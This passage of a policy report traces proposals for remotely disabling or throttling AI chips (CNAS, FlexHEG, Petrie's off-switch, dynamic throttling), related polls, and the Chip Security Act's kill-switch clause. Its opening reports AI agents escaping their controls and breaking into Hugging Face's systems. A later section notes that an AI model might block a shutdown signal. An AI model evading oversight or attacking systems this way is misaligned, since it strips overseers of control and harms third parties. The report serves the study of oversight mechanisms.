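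In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* presented the CNAS design under the heading "The proposed ultimate kill switch". The article was about rogue AI, and most of the other measures it described were for companies to use on their own systems. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs to act. OpenAI had revised its procedures after AI agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Its staff must now pause the activity when a monitor raises an alarm, unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

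Letting operating licences expire would be far too slow for that kind of emergency. A 30-day licence lasts 1,440 times as long as OpenAI's half-hour. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. If the licences in a data centre expired on evenly spread dates, and a regulator stopped renewing them one day before the break-in, only about one chip in 30 would have been disabled by the time it happened. Half would still have been running 15 days after renewals stopped. That delay may be tolerable when the aim is to make smuggled chips less valuable, but not when a system is attacking other computers.

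Even with much shorter licences, stopping a rogue system would require wider coverage than export enforcement does, because the system might move to any suitable hardware without the restriction. An export licence can be useful even if it covers only the chips most likely to be smuggled. Axios did report CNAS's view that countries would have to coordinate to get the mechanisms into all cutting-edge chips, and that existing versions needed better protection against attack. The word "ultimate" describes what the design might become if governments achieved both.

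### What the polls measured

The available polls do not show that people respond differently to chip controls when they hear the words "kill switch", so they do not support the claim that the phrase turned the public against such controls.

The closest poll is in the AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026), which reports an online survey of 1,023 likely American voters on 18 June. The survey described the Chip Security Act as a bill Congress was considering, under which exporters of advanced AI chips would have to "add checks and report signs" that the chips were going to prohibited destinations or customers. It then asked, "Do you support or oppose the Chip Security Act?" Sixty per cent supported it, 15 per cent opposed it and 24 per cent were unsure. The margin of error was 3.9 points. Support was 68 per cent among Republicans, 57 per cent among Democrats and 54 per cent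 among independents.

The question included no reference to location tracking or shutdown and no argument against the bill, so a respondent could have imagined anything from a customs form to a switch in the chip. The result shows that voters like the idea of catching illegal exports, but not what they think of any particular method.

A week earlier, the same organisation had surveyed 1,007 likely voters about AI systems themselves. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* reports support from 88 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans. Most voters evidently accept an off switch as a way to control AI. They might feel differently about a foreign government's power to disable a hospital's chips, which the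 survey did not cover. The gap between 86 and 60 per cent does not measure the effect of the word "switch", because respondents were agreeing or disagreeing with a statement about AI systems in the first survey and giving an opinion on an export bill in the second.

The June survey on AI systems asked about federal oversight in several ways. Support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight items, according to the AI Policy Institute. Some items offered a choice between two policies and others asked for support or opposition, and the policies also varied, so the range does not isolate the effect of wording either.

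The American Compass AI and China Survey (2026), which YouGov conducted in early May, asked 1,000 Americans about selling AI chips to China. Respondents first read arguments for and against, then chose between "We should sell AI chips to China" and "We should prohibit the sale of AI chips to China". A second question added the compromise of selling chips a year or two behind the best. In the end, 58 per cent favoured a complete ban, 33 per cent would sell only less advanced chips, and 9 per cent would sell the most advanced. A ban requires no new chip features, so these answers do not show whether people would accept tracking or shutdown instead.

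No known poll or experiment varies the label. A suitable experiment would give all respondents the same description of a chip feature, but call it a "kill switch" for a randomly chosen half and an "operating licence" for the rest. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about six percentage points, so detecting a smaller effect would require a larger sample. The experiment should also include a feature that only reports a chip's location. If calling that feature a "kill switch" reduced support for it, the label would be unfairly hurting support. If support fell only when the description said that someone else could stop the chip, people would be objecting to that power itself.

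## How researchers renamed and redesigned the mechanisms

After the first reports, researchers kept changing the names and designs of the mechanisms, though often not at the same time. By July 2026 they had written about hardware-enabled mechanisms, guarantees, pause buttons, off-switches and throttles. Some of these names came with a new design, while others referred to a design that had hardly changed. One name stayed the same while its design became much less strict.

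### A new name for on-chip governance

CNAS's working paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024) mostly replaced "on-chip governance mechanisms" with "hardware-enabled mechanisms". RAND had used nearly the same words in the title of its January 2024 report. CNAS's definition covers secure components in AI chips "or related hardware", so it could include a network card beside the chip.

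The working paper partly summarized CNAS's first report, and most of the designs were the same. Offline licensing had changed only in its heading, and CNAS says openly that the chip "throttles or turns off" once the licensed work is complete.

The limits on connecting chips did change. In RAND's "fixed set" design, the manufacturer chooses before the sale which chips can connect to each other. CNAS wanted the exporter to be able to update the limit after the sale, so that the rules could keep up with new ways of training AI. This would give the exporter more control than RAND's design does. The exporter could shrink a customer's usable cluster years after delivery, although each chip would keep working.

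CNAS was also more open about bad designs, and called some possible mechanisms "ill-advised". It praised Apple's Secure Enclave, which lets only legitimate system software run on an iPhone, and condemned the Clipper chip, an American government device with a built-in back door. This comparison separates open control from hidden access, but it does not settle the argument about kill switches, because Apple's module also restricts what an owner can run.

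CNAS shifted its priorities towards mechanisms that report information about chips. In January it wanted every export-controlled data-centre chip to include the hardware needed for licensing. In December it advised officials to start with country-level location checks, which cannot stop a chip from working, and to fund research on higher-stakes mechanisms. It warned that rushing out untested designs could force a choice between security and usability.

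The title of the 2025 report by O'Gara and colleagues mentions only "verifying" responsible AI development, but verification is just one of their four aims. The first is to make large-scale computing "governable", meaning that authorities can control access to it. Their offline licences would come from a regulator, and they mention deactivating chips that turn up in countries under export controls. They also want chips to prove facts about a training run without exposing the model, and they warn that careless designs would help governments spy on citizens. The report grew out of an August 2024 workshop, and its authors include Gabriel Kulp, the first author of RAND's report, and James Petrie, who had proposed licensing through firmware.

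O'Gara and colleagues would reserve licensing for cases where the risks from AI justified it, or where governments had less trust in the people using the chips. These conditions limit when a government should use its power to stop a chip, but the power is the same as in RAND's report. They are also cautious about CNAS's hope that better hardware would open up markets. They think such hardware might keep controls from spreading to more countries, but governments might need extremely high confidence in it before lifting existing controls.

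### How FlexHEG works

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, puts a second processor beside an AI chip to check that the chip follows agreed rules. The researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the concept. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024) invited teams to build it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a grant round for this research and calls the mechanisms "multilateral, privacy-preserving, and trustworthy".

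A British government research agency, ARIA, then commissioned three reports. In the first, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a system that would work like this:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip, its memory and a small "guarantee processor" inside a protective enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world, and can inspect the data and instructions that pass in either direction.
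2. As the chip works, the guarantee processor writes signed receipts that record which data it processed and how.
3. It combines the receipts into a narrower claim, such as "this model took less than a certain amount of computation to train". The owner can show this claim to a regulator or a foreign government without revealing the details.
4. If someone with the right authority has installed a set of rules, the guarantee processor also blocks any operation that would break them.
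5. The designers may also require regular firmware updates, for instance every three months. If the owner misses one, the guarantee processor blocks the chip.

When many chips work together, a report of how much computation they used can count the same operations twice. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give an example in which one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second. The second performs 1,000 more and sends its result back, along with the total of 3,000. If the first chip added that total to its own 2,000, it would report 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. To prevent this, each guarantee processor keeps a separate entry for every chip that contributed and updates an entry only when it receives a higher figure for that chip.

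No such processor could enforce every rule. A program that looks for weaknesses in a computer system may do the same calculations whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues accept that the chip cannot distinguish these purposes, so it could not enforce a rule against this kind of malicious use.

### What happens if someone opens the box

The enclosure contains sensors, such as a mesh of fine conductors whose electrical properties change if someone cuts through the wall. When they detect tampering, the system wipes the secret data inside, including the private key the chip uses to sign its claims. A thief could still have a working processor, but it could no longer prove its claims without the key.

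Designers can also make the chip disable itself permanently. It might blow many microscopic fuses, release a damaging electrical charge, or ignite nanothermite, a material that burns very hot. Petrie and Aarne consider this necessary only for promises about future use. To verify past work, an enclosure that visibly shows tampering is enough, because inspectors can find the damage and stop trusting the chip.

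Nobody could use this self-destruction as a remote kill switch, at least in the 2025 design. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper system separate from the guarantee processor so that no outside message can trigger it. An honest owner could still lose a chip by accident. The 2024 memo included an optional fail-safe that would destroy the chip if the enclosure lost all power, so a dead battery would destroy it just as an attempted break-in would.

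### Who can change the rules

The chip's owner, one government or a group of states could set the rules. Petrie and Aarne describe a "k of n" system, in which *n* parties hold signing keys and the chip accepts an update once *k* of them have signed it. They present this as a way to prevent any single party from imposing excessive restrictions.

It does prevent that, but the number needed to stop a chip may be different. Suppose that the chip also needs regular approval from the same parties to go on working. It then takes *k* parties to add a restriction, but only

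*n* − *k* + 1

parties to stop the chip, by refusing to sign. With five governments and a requirement of four signatures, four would have to agree on a new restriction, while two could shut everything down. A high threshold therefore protects owners from new rules and exposes them to a boycott.

Separate thresholds would help. Petrie and Aarne allow different kinds of update to need different numbers of signatures, and Petrie and colleagues mention a licence that any one of several governments could issue. If any one of the five governments could renew the licence, the chip would stop only if all five refused. But a smuggler would then need only one friendly government to renew it.

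Shared control also complicates the defence against backdoors. Petrie and Aarne would publish the design and let outsiders compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) adds an option for countries that distrust each other. Each of two rival blocs would make its own guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different answers. A secret instruction in one processor would produce a mismatch, but either bloc could also lock the device by making its own processor answer wrongly. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a single compromised processor could sabotage a chip. They also suggest using three processors and a majority vote, so that two could overrule the third.

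### Is a guarantee weaker than a kill switch?

The memo starts from the claim that AI governance requires "compliance guarantees". Petrie and Aarne write about developers making credible guarantees to others about their work. Read this way, a guarantee is a promise that hardware makes believable. It may also give someone the power to stop a chip, depending on how the system is set up.

If a FlexHEG only verifies, a chip owner who fails to produce a proof might lose a customer or face a penalty, but the chip would keep running. Petrie and colleagues say this version would give states no coercive power they did not already have.

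In what researchers call a binding commitment, owners place their own chips under a rule for a fixed period and cannot lift it early. This arrangement best fits the ordinary meaning of "guarantee". For example, two rival developers might each promise not to train a model above a certain size. Their chips would then block larger training runs, but only because the owners had chosen the restriction.

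When the rules come from outside, a required licence gives its issuer the same power over the chip as in the CNAS and RAND reports. Petrie and colleagues write that requiring a licence for all use of a chip would be "effectively a remote off-switch". They add in a footnote that a lapsing licence is the only reliable way to build one, because an owner could block a signal to stop. Sharing control among several governments changes who can use that switch but doesn't help an owner whose chip has been stopped.

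They do propose one real limit on this power, a "baseline ruleset" that they compare to a bill of rights. If a licence expired, the chip could still perform a set of permitted tasks. It might still run in a small cluster, or run a popular model that the authorities had already approved. A hospital that used such a model could keep using it during a dispute between governments. The baseline would weaken security, because the designers could not reliably force owners to install a repair if someone found a flaw in it.

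Davidad has been clear that control over computation is central to his idea. In *flexHEG*, a talk he gave in February 2025, he said that owners should be able to trust the hardware not to leak or alter their data, and governments should be able to trust it to prevent forbidden computations, even against the owner's wishes. He would publish the policies so that there was no "secret lever" for shutting an owner down. He thus answers the accusation of a backdoor but concedes most of the accusation of a kill switch. He also suggested that chips might receive new policies every ten minutes, to allow a quick response to an AI emergency. Such frequent updates would be much more useful in a crisis than a 30-day licence, but they would give an owner little time to appeal.

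FlexHEG kept its name but changed a good deal between the memo and the 2025 reports. In the original version, chips would enforce multilateral rules without reporting anything to anyone. According to the memo, this would require no chip registries, location checks or human inspections. That design was almost the opposite of location verification, which reveals information about a chip without restricting its use.

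Petrie and colleagues came to think that important parts of this plan were probably infeasible, at least at first. Many safety rules could not be defined precisely enough for a chip to check, states might see binding rules as a violation of their sovereignty, and complete trust in the hardware would be unjustified without a long record of use. Their version therefore makes enforcement optional and has users share some information. It would probably also need inspections, which would require a register of who owns the chips and where they are. Owners would have less privacy than under the memo's version, but they might avoid the kill switch.

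The original plan would also have restricted future updates so that no later government could add surveillance. Petrie and colleagues pointed out that designers would have to define "backdoor" or "kill switch" in a formal language, so that the chip could check each proposed rule against the definition. They doubted that early versions could do this.

### Researchers who chose blunter words

Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues put the restriction in the subtitle of *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), "Building the Pause Button". They treat offline licensing and fixed sets as mechanisms that could run on FlexHEG hardware or that governments could pursue separately. "Pause" is a fair word for a lapsed licence, because a new licence restarts the chip. Under their plan, hardware presented as a guarantee could also carry an off switch.

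Petrie (2025) used the term "off-switch" in the title of *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, published in September, five months after the FlexHEG reports he had helped write. He also described his 2024 proposal, which he had originally called "offline licensing", as a "firmware-based off-switch", a plainer name for the same design.

The new design would make the switch harder to remove. Petrie's firmware design relied on security hardware already in the chip, and a skilled attacker might defeat it at a single point. The embedded version would put thousands of small "security blocks" throughout the processor, each controlling a simple operation the chip needs to work. Petrie wanted to protect against stolen and diverted chips, and to let authorities react if AI suddenly became more dangerous, for example if a leading laboratory discovered that a common training method produces power-seeking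 systems that can develop biological weapons.

Each block starts with no allowance when the chip powers on. It generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use. The authoriser returns a signed licence for that number, and the licence adds to the block's allowance. When the allowance runs out, the block stops its part of the chip. A chip with faulty parts produces faulty results, so an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

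Petrie estimates that one block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up at most

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005,

or half a per cent of them. Designing and manufacturing the chips would still take years, and older chips without the blocks would remain in use for longer.

The authoriser would also have more power in one respect than under the 2024 firmware design, which let an owner who lost an allowance in a power cut load a spare licence. In the main version of the new design, each licence is tied to a fresh random number, so one issued for an earlier number would not work. Restarting a data centre would therefore require new permission for every chip. Petrie notes that the chips would never work again if an attacker destroyed all the keys used to issue licences. He recommends keeping backup keys in several places, and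 making licences last for days so that a broken connection does not stop legitimate work.

Petrie leaves open who should authorise chips, but suggests domestic regulators or the countries in an international agreement. Like FlexHEG, his design could require several parties to agree. The term "off-switch" therefore accurately describes what the hardware does, but doesn't indicate who would control it.

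### Whose hand is on the switch?

Miles Kellerman centred his reply to *Superintelligence Strategy* on the question of control. In that paper, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to weapons of mass destruction and want to keep the chips from rogue actors. Their section on firmware includes a chip that checks its own location and "can automatically deactivate or limit its functionality" if it has moved to an unauthorised area. They also propose periodic authorisation from the compute provider, and deactivation after tampering. The location check is a geofence and the periodic authorisation is an operating licence, so both are kill switches.

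Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, calls tracking and remote disablement "an enormous transfer of power to one actor: America". By his figures, Nvidia has between 70 and 95 per cent of the market for AI chip design, so any feature it adds will reach data centres worldwide. Washington can give Nvidia orders, and in a war it might tell the company to disable foreign customers' chips. Kellerman draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's idea of "weaponized interdependence", in which a state can coerce others by controlling a hub they all depend on. He cites the restrictions of August 2020, when the United States disrupted Huawei's chip supplies by threatening foreign manufacturers that used American technology.

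He also discusses the rumour that the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly, has a secret kill switch. It has none, but its foreign operators depend on the United States for maintenance, software updates and intelligence. The comparison supports his argument more strongly than he says, because an AI chip needs much less ongoing support than a jet and normally runs without anyone's permission once sold. A licence would therefore create a dependence that hardly exists now.

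Kellerman's title and his phrase "self-destruct button" exaggerate the proposal, since deactivating a chip in the wrong country need not destroy it. He is aware of two limits to his argument: Hendrycks and colleagues hope the tools will help adversaries prevent disasters together, and American power over chips would fade if China developed its own competitive designs. Neither point would help an owner in Europe or India who depended on American chips in the meantime.

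FlexHEG could eventually let a group of states hold the keys, which seems to answer Kellerman's objection directly, but the route that Petrie and colleagues sketch begins with American export controls. The United States might first require the technology in data centres in countries it only partly trusted, and international control would come later, perhaps after a serious AI incident. Davidad likewise said that the system might start under one government or a few. Until control was shared internationally, the United States could have exactly the power Kellerman objects to, and other countries would have to rely on it to give that power up.

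### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

The most recent proposal gives the control less power over the chip. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) call a full-chip kill switch the "bluntest mechanism". They argue that a complete shutdown would interrupt harmless work on the same chip and create a single point of failure, and that not every threat calls for one. They are also more concerned than earlier researchers about an AI model that misbehaves while legitimate users are running it.

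One proposal uses circuits that restrict a chip's internal memory by degrees. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting the L2 cache, a shared store of data, to an eighth of its capacity slowed a typical calculation for reading a prompt by 80 per cent. Making the cache eight times slower to respond had a similar effect on a calculation for writing the answer. At a fifth of its normal speed, the chip would take five times as long to finish a task, which might give people time to investigate. RAND's chip would run at 1 per cent of its normal speed once its licence expired, so a task would take a hundred times as long.

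The throttle has a new name and a new design, and it gives less power over the chip. It also acts when it receives a signal, rather than when an authorisation lapses. The signal would come from either a detector on the chip or a signed message from a trusted authority. Ma and colleagues leave open who that authority should be, and they expect that an AI model or a hostile person might try to block the message. Petrie had rejected "off" signals because they cannot reliably reach smuggled chips in shielded buildings. They make more sense in a data centre whose operator wants to slow the machine down.

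### The names and the powers behind them

The table lists the proposals by date, with CNAS's first report for comparison.

| Date | Name | Main function | Power to stop the chip | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | On-chip governance mechanism (CNAS) | Verification and operating licences | Yes, if a licence lapses or a firmware check fails | The licence issuer and whoever approves firmware |
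| August 2024 | FlexHEG, original version (*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*) | Enforcing agreed rules without reporting | Yes, for forbidden work; tampering disables the chip permanently | The group of parties that sets the rules |
| December 2024 | Hardware-enabled mechanism (CNAS) | Location checks, limits on connections, licences | Only through licences | The licence issuer; the exporter sets connection limits |
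| 2025 | Hardware-enabled mechanism for verification (O'Gara and colleagues) | Proofs about training and location, with optional enforcement | Yes, through licences or location locks | A regulator |
| March 2025 | Firmware-level features (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Keeping chips from unauthorised places and users | Yes, in the wrong place, without authorisation or after tampering | The compute provider, and whoever sets the permitted areas |
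| April 2025 | FlexHEG, broader version (Petrie and colleagues) | Verification, with optional rules and licences | None if it only verifies; full if all use needs a licence | Anyone from the owner to a group of states |
| June 2025 | Pause button (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*) | Halting AI development through licences and related controls | Yes | Governments or international bodies |
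| September 2025 | Embedded off-switch (Petrie) | Preventing unauthorised use | Yes, when the allowance runs out | Left open; perhaps regulators or treaty members |
| July 2026 | Dynamic throttling (Ma and colleagues) | Slowing AI work during a suspected threat | No; it slows the chip by degrees | Left open; a trusted authority or a detector on the chip |

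## The Chip Security Act and its clause on kill switches

The Chip Security Act is a bill in the US Congress that would make exporters of advanced AI chips help the Commerce Department detect smuggling. It has come closer to becoming law than the researchers' designs have, and in early December 2026 congressional leaders were about to attach it to the annual defence bill. The first version, from May 2025, would have ordered a study of ways to change how smuggled chips work. Later versions contain a clause under which the Act does not require kill switches. The clause does not ban them, although some supporters have described it as a ban.

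### The bills of May 2025

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced a companion bill in the House a week later with seven co-sponsors from both parties, including Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois.

The bill had two stages. The first would have tracked chips but provided no way to stop them from working. The Commerce Secretary would have had 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Export licence holders would have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had a different user or had been the target of tampering. The Secretary could also have kept a register of each exported chip's location and current user.

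The second stage went further. Within a year, the Commerce Department and the Defense Department would have assessed what other mechanisms chips should have. The bill listed four kinds of method for them to examine:

1. ways to prevent people from tampering with chips or disabling them;
2. "workload verification", which means checking what kind of computing a chip is doing;
3. "methods to modify the functionality" of chips that someone had acquired illicitly;
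4. any other method the Secretary considered appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

The third item could cover an operating licence, a geofence or a remote shutdown command, so critics who thought the bill might lead to kill switches read it correctly.

Senator Tom Cotton's office announced in *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries* that the two departments would "study" promising mechanisms. That was true, but if the Secretary judged any of the mechanisms appropriate, the bill also obliged the Secretary to require them on exported chips within two years of finishing the assessment, without another vote in Congress. A kill switch could therefore have become compulsory about three years after the bill passed.

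A requirement to build in an off switch would also have affected honest buyers. The study concerned only illicitly acquired chips, but a manufacturer cannot know in advance which chips will be smuggled, so it would have to build the switch into all of them. The bill would have applied any new requirement to every covered export, including chips sold to a German company that had broken no rule.

### When the clause entered

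The earliest known version with the clause is a draft substitute for the *Chip Security Act* (2025) dated 15 July 2025. The clause therefore cannot have been a response to Chinese officials summoning Nvidia on 31 July over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, or to the statement against kill switches that Nvidia published in August. Castro and others had been using the term "kill switch" for more than a year by the time of the draft, and the bill itself had given them a reason to use it.

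The July draft also gave the Commerce Department a year instead of 180 days, and it listed ways for exporters to comply: periodic audits at the customer's site, certificates from an American company that kept control of the chips, timed replies to a landmark server, or another method that the Secretary accepted. Audits and certificates do not need any feature in the chip, so it was no longer accurate to say that the bill would put a tracker in every exported chip, although the Secretary could still choose timed replies.

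In August, Huizenga prepared a version for the previous year's defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). It dropped the studies of workload verification and of changing a chip's functions but kept the catch-all study of "any other method". The draft was unfinished and still contained a bracketed question about what record the Commerce Department is supposed to keep. It was also inconsistent about later improvements, requiring the Secretary to develop incentives for companies to adopt them and, a page or two later, to make them compulsory. Congress did not enact the measure that year.

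### The committee text of March 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, while Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reported a 42–0 vote. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, presented the bill as a way to be confident that exported chips did not reach the Chinese military.

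The revised bill replaced the explicit requirement for location verification with a narrower one. Within a year, each exported chip would need a mechanism that could, as far as practicable, reliably show whether anyone had illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern", such as China. The first bill would have made an exporter report even a chip that had moved from the German address on its licence to one in France.

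The clause on kill switches seems to have survived the revision. FDD Action, a supporter of the bill, summarized it on the eve of the vote in *Action Alert* (2026), and the summary mentions a rule of construction about mechanisms that affect how a chip functions.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticised the committee's text as too weak. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal experience, pointed out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment before they arrive. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case support this point. The Commerce Department could avoid any risk of a kill switch by choosing scheduled audits, but it might catch few smugglers.

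The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the Act would require about $12 million of discretionary federal spending by 2031. That figure does not include what chipmakers and their customers would spend on compliance.

### The amendment of June 2026

Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the next defence bill, in a print dated 28 June. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) sets out a longer process. If Congress enacted it on 31 December 2026, the Secretary would have to recommend mechanisms to Congress by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September and issue a final rule by the end of that year. The rule could require companies to tell the Commerce Department whenever a mechanism still failed, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. A failed check would therefore lead to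 a report and perhaps an investigation, but the chip would keep running.

The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies. American companies and their subsidiaries would probably have the easiest time, because they could simply certify that all their chips were accounted for, provided they kept continuous control of them. A foreign owner could do the same only if the Secretary decided it was reliable. Otherwise it could expect audits or timed replies. Chips inside the United States would be exempt from all the requirements. This exemption illustrates Castro's argument from reciprocity, although the controls are much milder than the ones he attacked.

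In return, the amendment offers exporters only the possibility of looser controls. The Secretary's report would have to include any recommendations for relaxing export controls on chips that have the mechanisms. This resembles the exchange CNAS had proposed, except that the amendment doesn't require the Secretary to recommend any relaxation or anyone to carry it out. The Secretary could also waive the requirements, but only after making all three of these findings: that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that existing powers had not solved the problem of foreign chips outside the rules.

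Reviews of possible "enhancements" would follow by the end of 2028 and in each of the next three years. The Secretary could require an enhancement up to two years after the review that identified it, so the power would last until about the end of 2033.

| | Bills of May 2025 | Draft of August 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification | A mechanism that permits location verification | A mechanism that shows whether a chip has been diverted to a destination of concern |
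| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Can audits or certificates be enough? | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Study of changing how smuggled chips function | Yes | No | No |
| Study of workload verification | Yes | No | No |
| Study of any other way to prevent unauthorised use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Later mechanisms | Compulsory if the Secretary finds them appropriate | Compulsory if the Secretary identifies them | The Secretary may require them |
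| Kill switches and geofencing | Not mentioned | Not required | Not required |

### The defence bill in December 2026

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so sponsors of other bills try to attach them to it. The House passed its version of the 2027 act on 22 July 2026, as Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) reported. *Tech* (2026), a newsletter item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported a week earlier that the main package of Senate amendments would include the Chip Security Act and two related bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act deals with chipmaking equipment. Beijing denounced the plan, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

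Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed the three bills, although Huizenga had said in March that his bill supported the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In November, the former congressman Todd Tiahrt argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) that lawmakers should leave the chip measures out of the NDAA because they would harm the American chip industry.

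Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last the sponsors needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills in the defence package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The leaders were expected to publish the full package within days. Until they do, Huizenga's June amendment is the best guide to the final wording, though negotiators could still change the clause on kill switches.

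### Does the clause forbid a kill switch?

The clause is one of several "rules of construction", which tell courts and officials how to read a law. In the June amendment, it says that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" take any of the actions it lists. The first is requiring a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

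Because the clause uses the word "direct", it rules out only an order to the Secretary. It does not forbid the Secretary from requiring such a mechanism. A ban would need different wording, for example that the Secretary "may not require" one. The drafts of July and August 2025 have the same limitation, since one refers to "directing" the Secretary and the other to "requiring".

The clause still has some value to chip owners. The Act orders the Secretary to require reliable verification, and an official or member of Congress might argue that verification is reliable only if a chip stops working when it fails a check. The clause rules out that argument. It also means the Act does not require throttles or limits on connecting chips, because those hinder a chip's capability too.

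If the Act passes with the June wording, a future Secretary could still require a geofence on every exported chip. The yearly review has to examine any method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, which could include geofencing, and the Act would allow a rule requiring it if the Secretary then judged it an appropriate enhancement. A chipmaker could object that Congress had named geofencing as something outside the Act, but the Secretary could reply that Congress had only declined to order it.

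The chipmaker would have a better argument based on the word "enhancement". The reviews are supposed to improve mechanisms that detect diversion, and making a chip stop working in the wrong country does not improve detection. But the amendment also lists better compliance with export law as a purpose of the reviews, and a geofence would serve that purpose well. The outcome is uncertain, and the chipmaker might have trouble getting a court to decide it, because the amendment applies a section of the Export Control Reform Act that exempts export-control decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging government agencies.

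The Secretary might not need the new Act to require a geofence. The Commerce Department already attaches conditions to export licences. If a geofence could be one of them today, the clause would not take that power away, because another rule of construction in the June amendment preserves the department's other enforcement powers.

The clause had more effect in the August 2025 draft than it does in the June amendment. The August draft obliged the Secretary to require any enhancement that the review identified, and the clause would have removed that obligation if the review had identified a geofence. Under the June amendment, the Secretary "may" require enhancements but doesn't have to, so there is no obligation for the clause to remove. The sponsors made later mechanisms optional, which helps chip owners only if the Secretary is reluctant to impose them.

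Another small change weakened the clause. The 2025 drafts also did not require any mechanism that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, but the June amendment excludes only mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" it. The Secretary would have to decide how much damage counts as meaningful, which matters to the security specialists who oppose the bill.

### How well critics and supporters described the bill

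Wccftech, a hardware news site, raised the possibility of a kill switch in a headline. This was fair for the bills of May 2025, which ordered a study of changing how chips function and could have made the results compulsory, but it was a poor summary because the only immediate requirement was a location check. The headline would be much less justified for the June 2026 amendment, though not quite false, because the Secretary's power to require enhancements remains open-ended.

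The CAIS Action Fund made the opposite mistake when it claimed in its fact sheet that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches and similar features. The Act explicitly mentions them but doesn't forbid them. "Does not require" would have been accurate, and enough to answer anyone who said that the bill mandated an off switch. A sceptical reader who checks the stronger claim against the clause may conclude that supporters are hiding something.

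The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The association objected to the difficulty of tracking chips and did not claim that the bill would create a kill switch.

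The description fits some of the ways to comply better than others. Audits have been tested, because inspectors have counted equipment in foreign data centres for years. Timed replies could use the private keys that chips such as the H100 already have, but nobody has run a worldwide network of landmark servers to check hundreds of thousands of exported chips, so an exporter could reasonably call that method untested. "Potentially infeasible" is harder to defend, because the committee's text limits the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the Act passes. Foster also says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could implement the measures. The association would have had a stronger case against the original bill, which set a 180-day deadline for location checks on every covered export.

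Conservative supporters focused mostly on China. In their August letter to House leaders, American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation argued that the Chinese Communist Party was exploiting gaps in American export controls. The first stage of the Chip Security Act is meant to address those gaps. The dispute over kill switches is about what a Secretary might add in the second stage, which this argument does not cover.

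### Foster's plan for licences

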